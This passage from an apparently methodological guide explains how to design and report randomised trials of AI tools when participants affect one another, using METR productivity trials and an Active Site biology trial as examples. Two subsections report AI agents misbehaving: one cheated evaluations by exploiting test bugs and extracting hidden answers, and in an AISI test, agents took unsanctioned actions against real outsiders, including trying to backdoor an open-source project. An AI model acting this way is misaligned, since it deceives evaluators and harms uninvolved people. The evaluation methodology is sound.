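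Researchers can also register exploratory work as exploratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the task into segments that everyone attempts, defining measures for each segment, using several independent observers, and setting a standard for when observers may intervene. Researchers could register these choices in advance and state that they will not test a hypothesis. This would still limit selective reporting, because the size of an effect can depend on which measure is reported. In the pilot, the gap between the arms is 40 percentage points by the first measure in the table and 20 by the other two.

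An exploratory plan also has to deal with interference. The researchers isolated the pilot's participants from each other because they had lone attackers in mind, and they note that a study of groups would need a different choice. They also let experts help participants who were stuck. An expert who helps both arms can pass a useful trick from one to the other, so the plan should specify who may help and with what.

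### Entries for a registration form

A trial with possible interference needs these entries in addition to the usual ones, such as sample size and missing data:

- the date of registration, and any data the researchers had already seen
- the unit of randomisation and the procedure for assigning units
- the routes by which one unit's treatment could affect another, for each outcome
- the rule that defines a neighbour, with its data source, the dates of the data and the reason for each cut-off
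- the exposure levels, the code that assigns them, its test cases and the expected number of units at each level
- the saturation levels, the number of clusters at each, and the treatment of clusters that miss their level
- the primary estimand, as a formula or a full sentence, and its single outcome
- the date from which each unit counts as treated
- the definition of contamination, how the researchers will measure it, and any extra analysis it will trigger
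- the evidence that would count as unexpected spillover, and the response to it
- the model version and settings in each arm, and the rule for a change during the trial
- the location of the deviation log and the person who keeps it
- the analyses that are exploratory
- the details withheld for security, the reason, and who may see them

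## Denominators and participant flow

If a trial report states that 6% of staff acted on a harmful AI output, readers need to know the denominator (the number of staff used to calculate the percentage) and who dropped out between recruitment and analysis. CONSORT's flow diagram gives both for an ordinary trial, but a trial with interference needs extra counts.

### From assessment to analysis

Suppose a company tests the warning tool by giving it to whole teams. The company assesses 46 teams, with 470 people in total. Four managers refuse to take part and two teams already use a similar tool, which leaves 40 teams of ten to randomise.

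| Stage | Tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 20 teams, 200 people | 20 teams, 200 people |
| Received the assigned condition | 19 teams, 178 people | 20 teams, 197 people |
| Lost before the outcome was measured | 9 people | 1 team of 10, and 6 other people |
| Analysed | 20 teams, 191 people | 19 teams, 184 people |

The exclusions before randomisation show whom the result describes. If the four managers refused because their teams were too busy, the result may not apply to busy teams. These exclusions can't make the two arms differ, because they happened before the arms were formed.

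In the tool arm, one team's computers could not run the tool and 12 people in other teams never opened it. In the other arm, three people borrowed a login, which is contamination. The company still analyses all of these people in their assigned arms, so the analysis of the tool arm includes 191 people, although only 178 received the tool.

People leave the analysis only when their outcome is missing, here because 15 people resigned and the company dissolved one team. Losses after randomisation can bias the comparison, because the treatment may have caused them. If constant warnings drive careless staff to resign, the tool arm will look more careful than it is. The diagram should therefore give the reasons for losses in each arm.

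When units interfere, a departure also affects the people who stay. If a team of ten has five people with the tool and two of those five resign, the team's saturation falls from 50% to 37.5%. In world A, where users warn their colleagues, the rate of harmful actions among the team's untreated members rises from 16% to 17%, although nothing in their own rows of the data has changed.

### Counts that interference adds

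A trial can have far fewer unexposed people than controls, because controls can be exposed to the treatment through their contacts. Suppose the company instead tosses a coin for each of 400 people, and each person has two close contacts in the trial. About 200 people will be controls, but only about 50 of them will have no close contact with access to the tool. If ten of those 50 resign and no other controls do, the control arm loses 5% of its people but the unexposed group loses 20%. A report that compares exposure levels therefore needs to give the numbers randomised, lost and analysed at each level.

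Some people's exposure will be unknown. The researchers know whether they gave a person the tool, but they need extra data to know whether that person's contacts have it. Suppose the contact records are missing for 40 of the 200 controls, perhaps because they use a different messaging app. A program that looks up their contacts and finds none may record them as unexposed. If the missing records are typical, 30 of the 40 do have a treated contact. With a true rate of 20% for unexposed controls and 16% for exposed ones, the "unexposed" group then averages

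$$\frac{50 \times 20 + 30 \times 16}{80} = 18.5\%,$$

and the spillover effect appears to be −2.5 percentage points instead of −4. Unknown exposure should have its own row in the report. The researchers can then show how the result changes if they leave these people out or count them all as exposed.

The treatment may also reach people who never enrolled, such as contractors, customers or staff who declined to take part. Suppose without the tool, staff commit 20 harmful actions a week and contractors commit 5. Staff with the tool pass flagged work to contractors, and the figures become 14 and 11. A trial that measures only staff would show a 30% fall, but the company's total is still 25. Researchers often can't count exactly how many unenrolled people the treatment could reach, but they can estimate the number, explain how, and say whether they measured any outcomes for these people.

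### People who join after the assignment

Recruiting people after assigning their teams, a problem mentioned earlier, can make even a useless treatment look effective.

Suppose each arm has 200 staff, of whom half are cautious and act on 10% of harmful outputs, and half are careless and act on 30%. The tool has no effect. Cautious people like the idea of it and careless people don't, so they volunteer at different rates:

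| | Tool teams | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious volunteers | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Careless volunteers | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| All volunteers | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Average rate of harmful actions | 17.1% | 20% |

The tool has no effect, but it appears to lower the rate by almost 3 points. The flow diagram would look balanced, with 140 volunteers in each arm, so the report also has to state when people volunteered and what they knew. If the researchers measured the volunteers' behaviour before the trial, comparing it between arms could reveal the imbalance.

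The simplest remedy is to enrol people before assigning the teams. If that is impossible, researchers can use routine records, where consent rules allow, to measure everyone who was on a team on the day of assignment, whether or not they volunteered. Someone who doesn't know the assignments can also recruit the participants.

Reports should list people who join a team later in the trial in a separate row, along with transfers between arms. A person who moves from a tool team to a control team may bring knowledge of the tool's warnings, so even a few transfers can affect the results.

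### Tasks that developers kept back

Selection can also occur before randomisation, as it did in two trials by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In the first (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*), experienced developers listed real tasks from their own projects. For nearly all tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers could not easily distort the comparison. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had predicted that AI would reduce the time by 24%.

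The counts for the flow of developers and tasks are in several appendices. Put together, they look like this:

| Stage | Developers | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in an interest survey | 51 (50 in another appendix) | |
| Selected after screening | About 20 | |
| Excluded after starting | 3 | |
| Left unfinished | | 7 without AI, 6 with AI allowed |
| Dropped on purpose | | 24 |
| Analysed | 16 | 110 without AI, 136 with AI allowed |

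The last three rows suggest that the researchers randomised about 283 tasks for these 16 developers, so roughly 13% were not analysed. The 13 unfinished tasks are split fairly evenly between the conditions, and developers who finished all their tasks showed a similar slowdown of 21%. The 24 dropped tasks could have biased the result more if developers had dropped them because they couldn't use AI. Becker and colleagues asked the developers, reviewed the tasks, and concluded that this was not the reason. Reporting the number of dropped tasks in each condition would let readers check this.

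Developers dropped three of those 24 tasks because someone else had already done them. Two of the trial's 16 developers worked on the same project, the JavaScript library stdlib. If AI had made one of them faster, that developer could have finished tasks that the other had planned to do. Nothing suggests that this happened often, but a row for tasks completed by other people would show any such cases.

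The denominator also matters when researchers check whether participants followed the rules. In this trial, reviewers found AI use in 3 of 54 labelled screen recordings (about 6%) of tasks for which AI was forbidden. The other tasks in that condition had no labelled recording, and the researchers labelled shorter recordings first, so the rate may not hold for longer tasks. The data also exclude three developers, one of them for widespread cheating, so the 6% applies only to the developers who remained.

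METR began a second trial with newer AI tools in August 2025 and had a much more serious selection problem. In a February update, METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial and 47 were new.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
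| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change from +19% to −18% may partly reflect who took part, as well as a year of progress in AI. METR thinks AI probably did help developers more by early 2026, but calls the data only very weak evidence of how much more. An increasing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. After the first trial, one developer had already said they were unlikely to join another for this reason. Only ten of the original 16 developers are in the returning group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

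In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of the developers who did join said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A few such tasks can change the result. Suppose 5 of a developer's 100 tasks take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it, while the other 95 take 2 hours either way. Across all 100, AI lowers the average time from 2.9 hours to 2, a fall of 31%. If the developer keeps those five tasks out of the trial, it finds no effect, however well the researchers randomise the rest. The comparison is fair for the 95 tasks in the trial, but it does not measure the effect on the tasks where AI helps most.

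Some developers also submitted tasks and then failed to finish those for which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. These losses occur after randomisation, so they can bias the comparison even among tasks in the trial. If developers give up on the slowest tasks, the remaining tasks without AI take less time on average, and the trial underestimates the benefit of AI. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger than its estimates, though it notes that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks.

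A standard flow diagram would miss the tasks that developers chose not to submit. Researchers can ask developers about these tasks, as METR did, or collect a full list of planned tasks before explaining the experiment. METR is also considering shorter trials with better pay, and randomising developers instead of tasks. Randomising developers would give them less reason to select tasks, because each would use AI for every task or none, but they may be even less willing to join if they risk working without AI throughout. This design would also have less power to detect an effect.

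### Averaging over people or over clusters

Once the counts are clear, the report has to state whether each person or each cluster has equal weight. Let cluster $j$ have $n_j$ members and an effect of $\tau_j$, and let there be $J$ clusters. The two averages are

$$\text{participant average} = \frac{\sum_j n_j \tau_j}{\sum_j n_j}, \qquad \text{cluster average} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \tau_j.$$

Suppose a tool has an effect of −2 percentage points in a team of 90 and −12 in a team of 10. The participant average is

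$$\frac{90 \times (-2) + 10 \times (-12)}{100} = -3,$$

while the cluster average is $(-2-12)/2 = -7$. A company that wants to reduce the total number of people who act on harmful outputs needs the −3. The −7 is more useful to someone who wants to know what the tool does for a team on average, such as a researcher comparing ways of organising teams.

The participant and cluster averages differ here because the effect depends on team size, which is likely under interference. Everyone in a team of 10 may hear a warning within an hour, whereas most people in a team of 90 may never hear it. Losing a small cluster can then change both averages a great deal. If the team of 10 drops out, the trial loses only 10% of its people, but the participant average moves from −3 to −2 and the cluster average from −7 to −2.

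The choice of denominator also matters when researchers randomise tasks within people. The developers in METR's first trial completed between 2 and 28 tasks each, and the five busiest completed 112 of the 246. The main analysis gave each task equal weight, so the busiest developer counted 14 times as much as the least busy. Averaging over developers instead could have given a different figure. Becker and colleagues also estimated the effect for each developer and found that 75% were slower with AI, so the slowdown was not confined to a few busy people.

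### Runs in which the agent cheats

Evaluators of AI agents have to decide which runs belong in the denominator. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It aimed to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half of the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

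Evaluators can count a cheating run as a failure, discard it, or count it as a success. For a single task with $n$ runs, of which $s$ are honest successes and $c$ involve cheating, the success rates are

$$\frac{s}{n}, \qquad \frac{s}{n-c}, \qquad \frac{s+c}{n}.$$

The table gives these rates for an invented task and for METR's actual results across all tasks. The invented task has ten runs, of which two are honest successes and six involve cheating.

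| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate, invented task | METR's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2/10 = 20% | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 2/4 = 50% | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | 8/10 = 80% | Over 270 hours | – |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This can understate what a model can do, because a model that cheats might have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do.

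Discarding the cheating runs assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well in them as it did in the others. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the easier ones. If it cheats in every run of a task, discarding leaves $0/0$ and the task disappears from the evaluation. This happened to several long tasks in METR's data, which helps explain why that confidence interval is so wide. METR's set had few long tasks to begin with. Only 5 of its 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

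METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend in AI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Evaluators in this position should report all three figures, with the number of honest successes, failures and cheating runs for each range of task lengths. They should also include the prompts where they can, because METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

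### Runs, actions and bystanders

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an example in which one outcome can occur several times in the same run. AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on two simulated networks, with access to the open internet. The institute catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project.

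The 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, so 8.2% of runs were affected. Dividing the actions by the runs gives 15.6 actions per 100 runs, which could easily pass for 15.6% of runs. AISI also gives the number of runs for the two models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which allows the same calculation for each:

| Model | Runs | Runs affected | Actions | Actions per 100 runs |
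|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 17 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 2 | 5.7 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 19 | 15.6 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the figure of nine runs out of 43 for Mythos 5.

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns that 17 actions against 2 is a count, not a rate, because AISI has not established that the two models ran under matching conditions. Readers can calculate rates from the number of runs, but the warning still applies to any comparison between the models. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. If one model had more of these runs, or more runs on the harder network, its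 rate would be higher for that reason alone. A fair comparison requires the number of runs for each model, broken down by network and prompt version.

Later agents also found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the runs were not independent. A useful breakdown would separate the runs that ended before this material was online from those that could have found it. The 19 actions are even less independent, as most were part of one agent's sustained effort.

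Runs also differ in length. According to The Hacker News, the agent behind the malicious code spent 34 hours trying to get it accepted. AISI stopped all runs of the evaluation within an hour of its security alert, and the agents in any runs it cut short had less time to do harm. Readers could judge how much this matters from the number of runs stopped early and the total hours each model ran.

The people the agent targeted were never part of the evaluation. The agent found one developer because a software project's name matched a keyword in the challenge, and another through a similar coincidence. Neither had any connection with AISI. When agents have internet access, the evaluation's flow diagram therefore needs a count of the outsiders they contacted or affected, even though no one could have listed these people in advance.

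### A template for the counts

Authors can use this table next to the flow diagram, with one column for each arm or saturation. They can leave out rows that don't apply but should keep rows with a count of zero, because a missing row could also mean that nobody checked.

| Row | Clusters | People, tasks or runs | Details to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed | Total | Total | Source, and reasons for exclusion |
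| Declined or kept back before assignment | Total | Total or estimate | How many objected to being a control |
| Randomised | Number per arm | Number per arm | Date, and range of cluster sizes |
| Joined or changed arm after assignment | – | Number per arm | Whether they knew the cluster's condition |
| Received the assigned condition | Number per arm | Number per arm | Method of checking, and number checked |
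| Controls who obtained the treatment | Number | Number | Source of the treatment |
| At each exposure level | – | Number randomised, lost and analysed | Rule that defines the level |
| Exposure unknown | – | Number per arm | Reason, and effect on the result |
| Lost or stopped early | Number per arm | Number per arm | Reason, and time completed |
| Broke the rules of the task | – | Number per arm | Whether counted as failure, discarded or success |
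| Analysed | Number per arm | Number per arm | Separate figures for each outcome |
| Had the outcome | – | Number affected, and number of events | Whether one unit can have several events |
| Within reach but not enrolled | Number or estimate | Number or estimate | Any outcomes measured |

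## Intention-to-treat analysis when controls are exposed

An intention-to-treat (ITT) analysis keeps every randomised person in the arm they were assigned to, even if they did not follow the assignment. A control participant who used a forbidden chatbot still counts as a control, and a treated participant who never opened it still counts as treated.

Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, and dropping people afterwards can undo that. Suppose a company assigns 100 staff to a course on phishing and 100 to no course, and the course has no effect. In each arm, 20 busy people fall for 40% of phishing emails and the other 80 fall for 10%, so both arms average 16%. The busy people in the treatment arm skip the course. If the researchers drop them, that arm's rate falls to 10%, and the course appears to lower the rate by 6 percentage points. The researchers can't tell which 20 people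 to drop from the control arm, because no one there had a course to skip.

### Assignment while others are treated

ITT remains a fair comparison when units interfere, but its meaning changes. If a separate coin toss decides each person's assignment, ITT estimates

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[y_i(1;\mathbf{Z}_{-i}) - y_i(0;\mathbf{Z}_{-i})\right],$$

where $\mathbf{Z}_{-i}$ is everyone else's assignment and the expectation averages over the ways their coin tosses could fall. This is the direct effect at the trial's saturation, with assignment in place of actual use, so it does not compare the trial with a world in which nobody received the treatment. In world A, where users of the warning tool tip off their colleagues, ITT gives −6 points at 50% saturation, but the treated arm's rate is 10 points lower than it would be if nobody had the tool.

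*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating results that attributes the effect to "assignment to" an AI access condition and names the counterfactual. When units interfere, "no access" is too vague a counterfactual, and "assignment to no tool, in teams where half of the staff had it" is better.

### Events after randomisation

In 2019, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets standards for drug trials, published an addendum, E9(R1). Under it, researchers should define their estimand by the treatments compared, the population, the outcome, the summary measure and the handling of intercurrent events. An intercurrent event happens after treatment starts and affects what the outcome means or whether it exists. Examples are a patient stopping the drug, taking another one or dying.

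The addendum describes five strategies. The table applies them to a control participant who starts using a chatbot in week three of an eight-week trial.

| Strategy | Handling of this participant |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the week-eight result as it stands |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result this person would have had without the chatbot |
| Composite | Make the event part of the outcome, for example by counting only successes without forbidden help |
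| While on treatment | Use the results up to week three |
| Principal stratum | Ask only about people who would follow either assignment |

ITT normally goes with the treatment policy strategy. The usual examples of intercurrent events concern the participant's own treatment or health, but authors can also list events that reach a participant through someone else, such as a treated colleague passing on a chatbot's answer. Under the treatment policy strategy, the control's result is still used as observed, and the estimand is the one in the formula above. The hypothetical strategy instead targets the result the control would have achieved without that answer. This requires a model of who helped whom, so the estimate is only as credible as the exposure mapping behind it.

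### Adjusting for people who ignored their assignment

Researchers often want to know the effect of using a tool as well as the effect of being assigned to it. Suppose 90% of the treatment arm and 30% of controls use an AI tool, and using it adds 10 percentage points to a person's success rate. The treatment arm gains 9 points on average and the control arm gains 3, so the ITT effect is 6 points.

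Dividing ITT by the difference in use gives the complier average causal effect:

$$\frac{\text{difference in outcomes}}{\text{difference in use}} = \frac{6}{0.9 - 0.3} = 10.$$

To see why this works, suppose that 30% of people would use the tool in either arm, 10% would use it in neither, and 60% (the compliers) would use it only if assigned to it. Assignment makes no difference to the others, so the whole ITT effect comes from compliers. An average effect of 10 among compliers therefore gives an ITT effect of $0.6 \times 10 = 6$.

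The calculation assumes that nobody would use the tool only if assigned to control. It also assumes that assignment affects a person's outcome only through that person's own use. Spillover can violate this second assumption, called the exclusion restriction. Suppose people with the tool help colleagues in the control arm who don't use it, but not non-users in the treatment arm, who could open the tool themselves. If this help adds 2 points to those colleagues' success rate, the control arm gains another $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$ points, ITT falls to 4.6, and the adjustment gives $4.6/0.6 \approx 7.7$.

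The 7.7 combines two effects of assignment, so it is not the effect of the tool on anyone. Compliers score 8 points higher if assigned to the tool, because they gain 10 from using it but lose 2 from receiving less help. People who would never use it score 2 points lower if assigned to it, because their colleagues stop helping them. The adjustment attributes both effects to compliers.

The result depends on who receives the 2 points:

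| Who gains 2 points from other people's use | Gain in treatment arm | Gain in control arm | ITT | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Non-users in the control arm | 9 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Non-users in both arms | 9.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Everybody | 11 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

If non-users in both arms gain, the 8 correctly measures only what a person gains by using the tool when colleagues already pass on its advice. If everybody gains, the results are identical to those with no spillover, but each user is 12 points better off than if the tool didn't exist. A trial with a single saturation can't distinguish the first row from the last.

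The error is larger when the difference in use between arms is small. If 70% of controls used the tool, the ITT effect without spillover would be 2 points. Help for the remaining 30% would lower it by 0.6 points, to 1.4, and dividing by the 0.2 difference in use would give an adjusted effect of 7 points, which is 3 points too low. Authors who report an adjusted effect should therefore give the share of users in each arm, their definition of use, and their reasons for thinking that assignment affected the outcome only through use of the tool.

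### The Active Site trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues illustrates these analyses. It is the largest published test of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory biology. Active Site, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities in synthetic biology, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The trial gave 77 novices both LLMs and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. All participants had four hours of training in using LLMs before the assignment.

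Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no protocols, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The LLM arm could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers. This arm also received new models as they came out during the trial, including GPT-5 in August. The researchers blocked AI tools, email and messaging apps for the control arm. Controls could read discussion forums but not post questions.

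Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 sessions. The other 25 left early or attended fewer. The main analysis kept them in their assigned arms as non-completers, and the per-protocol analysis excluded them. Differences are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Internet only | With LLMs | Difference, all 153 | P | Difference, per-protocol | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.759 | −1.6 | 0.754 |
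| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | +4.2 | 0.329 | +3.1 | 0.408 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 | 0.059 | +17.2 | 0.025 |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | −2.8 | 0.752 | −3.1 | 0.745 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | +6.3 | 0.192 | +6.3 | 0.241 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | +3.8 | 0.290 | +4.7 | 0.280 |

On the main outcome, the two analyses agree because all nine people who completed the core tasks also met the attendance rule. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. The 95% confidence interval for the main difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, so the trial had much less power than intended.

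Other evidence points to a modest benefit. The LLM arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. They also pooled all five tasks in a model fitted after seeing the data, and estimated that the success rate with LLMs was 1.42 times the rate without them (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

Cell culture is the only task where the choice of analysis moves the p-value across 0.05, but the evidence changes less than the p-values suggest. The published rates imply that 53 people in the LLM arm and 42 controls succeeded, compared with 51 and 40 in the per-protocol analysis, so excluding the 25 people removed two successes from each arm. The tests were one-sided, and two-sided p-values would be roughly twice as large. The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks because they considered each a separate skill. Both 0.059 and 0.025 are well above the 0.005 threshold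 that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims.

The trial defined "per-protocol" by attendance, so a control who used a chatbot but came to every session stayed in the per-protocol analysis. The rule also included anyone who succeeded at all five tasks before the end, whatever their attendance, so inclusion depended partly on the outcome. At most nine people could have qualified that way, so it can't have mattered much in this trial. In a trial with easier tasks, it could favour whichever arm finished sooner.

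In the exit survey, the researchers asked controls whether they had ever used an AI tool during the study. Sixty-five said never, two said once, two said occasionally, and seven gave no answer because they had withdrawn or the researchers had lost contact with them.

These counts allow a rough adjustment for actual use. In the LLM arm, 75 of 77 people used the models. If only four controls did, the difference in use is 92 percentage points and the cell culture effect rises from 13.6 to 14.7 points. If the seven who did not answer also used AI, it rises to 16.4. Both figures are probably overcorrected, because the adjustment gives the same weight to a control who opened a chatbot once as to someone who had access to LLMs for eight weeks.

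### Could advice have crossed the laboratory?

Hong and colleagues kept the arms in separate rooms and forbade participants to study the tasks outside their sessions, but they report no analysis of spillover. The survey question would not have identified a control who never used a chatbot but heard what one had recommended. The researchers had advertised at Boston-area universities, and many participants were undergraduates from the area, so some may have known people in the other arm.

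For the main outcome, the control arm's low success rate limits how much shared advice could have mattered. Leaving chance aside, if all five successful controls owed their success to advice from the LLM arm, the control rate without that advice would have been zero. The estimated effect of LLM access would then have been 5.2 points, still far below the 21.6 points the researchers had planned to detect. In cell culture, however, there were 42 successes among controls, so shared advice could have hidden a large part of the effect.

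A future trial could add two exit survey questions, asking whether participants discussed the tasks with anyone in the other arm and what they learned. The paper also does not report how much participants in the same arm talked to each other or which equipment the arms shared.

### The dispute over removing rule-breakers

Some practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed would exclude controls who used AI, including any who admit it when offered amnesty after the trial. A primary intention-to-treat (ITT) analysis has to include these participants as controls.

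A control participant who used the AI no longer shows what people can do without it. Drug researchers often call intention-to-treat analysis conservative because it tends to understate a drug's benefit, but in a trial of dangerous capabilities the same tendency makes a model look safer than it is.

But rule-breakers may differ from everyone else. In the earlier example without spillover, 30% of people would use the tool in either arm. Suppose these people are unusually capable and would succeed 50% of the time without it, compared with 20% for everyone else. Using the tool still raises anyone's success rate by 10 percentage points.

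| Analysis | Treatment arm | Control arm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITT | 38% | 32% | 6 |
| Remove controls who used the tool | 38% | 20% | 18 |
| Remove everyone who did not follow their assignment | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| ITT adjusted for use | – | – | 10 |

Removing people who broke their assignment takes the most capable people out of the control arm but leaves similarly capable people in the treatment arm. This raises the estimate to 18 or 20 points, although using the tool adds only 10. The bias would reverse if controls turned to the tool because they were struggling. If those people had a success rate of 5% instead of 50%, removing everyone who broke their assignment would give an effect of 5 points, which is lower than even the intention-to-treat estimate.

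Interference gives another reason to keep exposed controls in the analysis. If a control used a chatbot and told two other controls what it recommended, excluding the first control would still leave two exposed controls in the data.

Excluding four people from an arm of 76 does little harm as a secondary analysis. At 30% contamination, exclusion would be a poor substitute for either ITT or the adjustment for use. An amnesty is still useful because the adjustment needs an accurate count of the controls who used the tool. Logs also help with this count. Paskov and colleagues note that trials of AI produce unusually detailed records of prompts and tool use, though logs on study devices miss use on a participant's own phone.

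### What a determined user could do

Rather than the average effect of assignment, a safety team may want to know whether a model would let a capable and persistent person do something dangerous that they could not otherwise do. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners aimed, at least in part, to assess worst-case misuse.

A small average effect can hide a large effect on the people who matter most. Suppose that access to AI raises the chance of success from 10% to 60% for the 5% of novices who work with it best, and does nothing for the other 95%. The average effect is 2.5 percentage points. A trial with 77 people per arm would have about four of these novices in each arm, so it could expect only two extra successes and would probably find no significant difference. But if the people who attempt an attack are mostly those who work well with AI, the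 relevant effect is 50 points.

In a post for METR, one of the researchers who ran the Active Site trial points out that such trials measure a model's capability and people's ability to use it together. Many participants may be slow to learn to use an AI well, and other developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. For instance, 40% of the LLM arm never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped them work out why an experiment failed. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk.

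The trial provides little evidence that such a hidden group existed. In the LLM arm, an increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture, but the 95% interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73. Participants chose how much to use the models, so even a clear association would not show that heavier use helped. The METR post also raises the possibility that the benchmarks simply led experts to expect too much.

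The case for a second estimand is strong, because what access did for the average novice is a different question from what it could do for a determined user. A per-protocol analysis answers the second question poorly, since attending 35 sessions is little evidence of skill with AI. Researchers can do better by choosing the population before they randomise. They could recruit people who already use AI well, train them for longer and pay them for success, then run an ITT analysis on that group. This keeps the protection of random assignment and changes only the population the result describes.

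If researchers instead look for such people within a general sample, they should measure skill before assignment. Hong and colleagues tested non-verbal reasoning at the end of the study, when only 127 of the 153 participants took the test. Participants with higher scores were more successful at cell culture, but the benefit of LLM access did not vary detectably with score. This comparison excluded people who had already left the study.

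A determined user may also work with others. If the threat is a group, researchers should randomise teams and let members share what the AI tells them, because a real group could do the same. Control teams then need stricter monitoring than usual, since people with the skill and motive to succeed are also the most likely to get around a block on AI access.

### Analyses to show side by side

The table uses the Active Site trial to show how a report could present its results. Effects are in percentage points, and the adjusted figures use the published counts of AI use.

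| Analysis | People included | Core tasks | Cell culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITT | All 153, as assigned | −1.4 | +13.6 |
| Excluding controls who admitted AI use | 149 | Same conclusion | Same conclusion |
| Per-protocol, by attendance | 128 | −1.6 | +17.2 |
| Adjusted for AI use | All 153 | −1.5 to −1.7 | +14.7 to +16.4 |
| Controls with and without contact with the LLM arm | Controls with known contacts | Not reported | Not reported |
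| Determined users | People chosen before assignment | Not estimated | Not estimated |

Researchers should report the intention-to-treat (ITT) estimate first, and include it in the abstract, unless they registered a different primary estimand. They should give every other estimate a confidence interval and a sentence stating its assumptions. If they compare controls by how much contact they had with treated people, they should also adjust for each control's total number of contacts, because people with many contacts may differ from people with few.

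Authors should explain any large gap between rows. A per-protocol effect above the ITT effect can mean that the treatment works only for people who persist, or that weaker participants left the treatment arm and stronger ones left the control arm. Comparing the remaining participants' baseline characteristics helps distinguish between these explanations. In the Active Site trial, the 64 people left in each arm had similar ages, education and prior laboratory experience, which makes the second explanation less likely.

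## Estimates and uncertainty under interference

To estimate a spillover effect, researchers usually have to compare people by exposure instead of by assignment. Even if everyone has the same chance of being assigned the tool, their chances of each exposure can differ. If a random half of staff get the tool, a person with one contact has a 50% chance of having a treated contact, while a person with five contacts has about a 97% chance. Well-connected people are therefore overrepresented in the exposed group, and they might behave differently even if nobody had the tool.

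### Weighting by the chance of exposure

Researchers can correct for this because they know each person's chance of landing at each exposure level. In a trial that assigns the tool by a separate coin toss for each person, the chance that a person and all three of their contacts go without it is $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$. If this happens, the analysis gives the person a weight of 16, to represent similar people who landed at other exposure levels. A person with one contact has a chance of 1/4 and a weight of 4.

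Let $\pi_i(d)$ be the chance that the design puts person $i$ at exposure level $d$, and let the sums below run over the people who actually landed there. Aronow and Samii use two estimators of the average outcome at that level, named after Horvitz and Thompson and after Hájek:

$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{HT}}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,D_i=d}\frac{Y_i}{\pi_i(d)}, \qquad \hat{\mu}_{\text{Hájek}}(d) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,D_i=d} Y_i/\pi_i(d)}{\sum_{i:\,D_i=d} 1/\pi_i(d)}.$$

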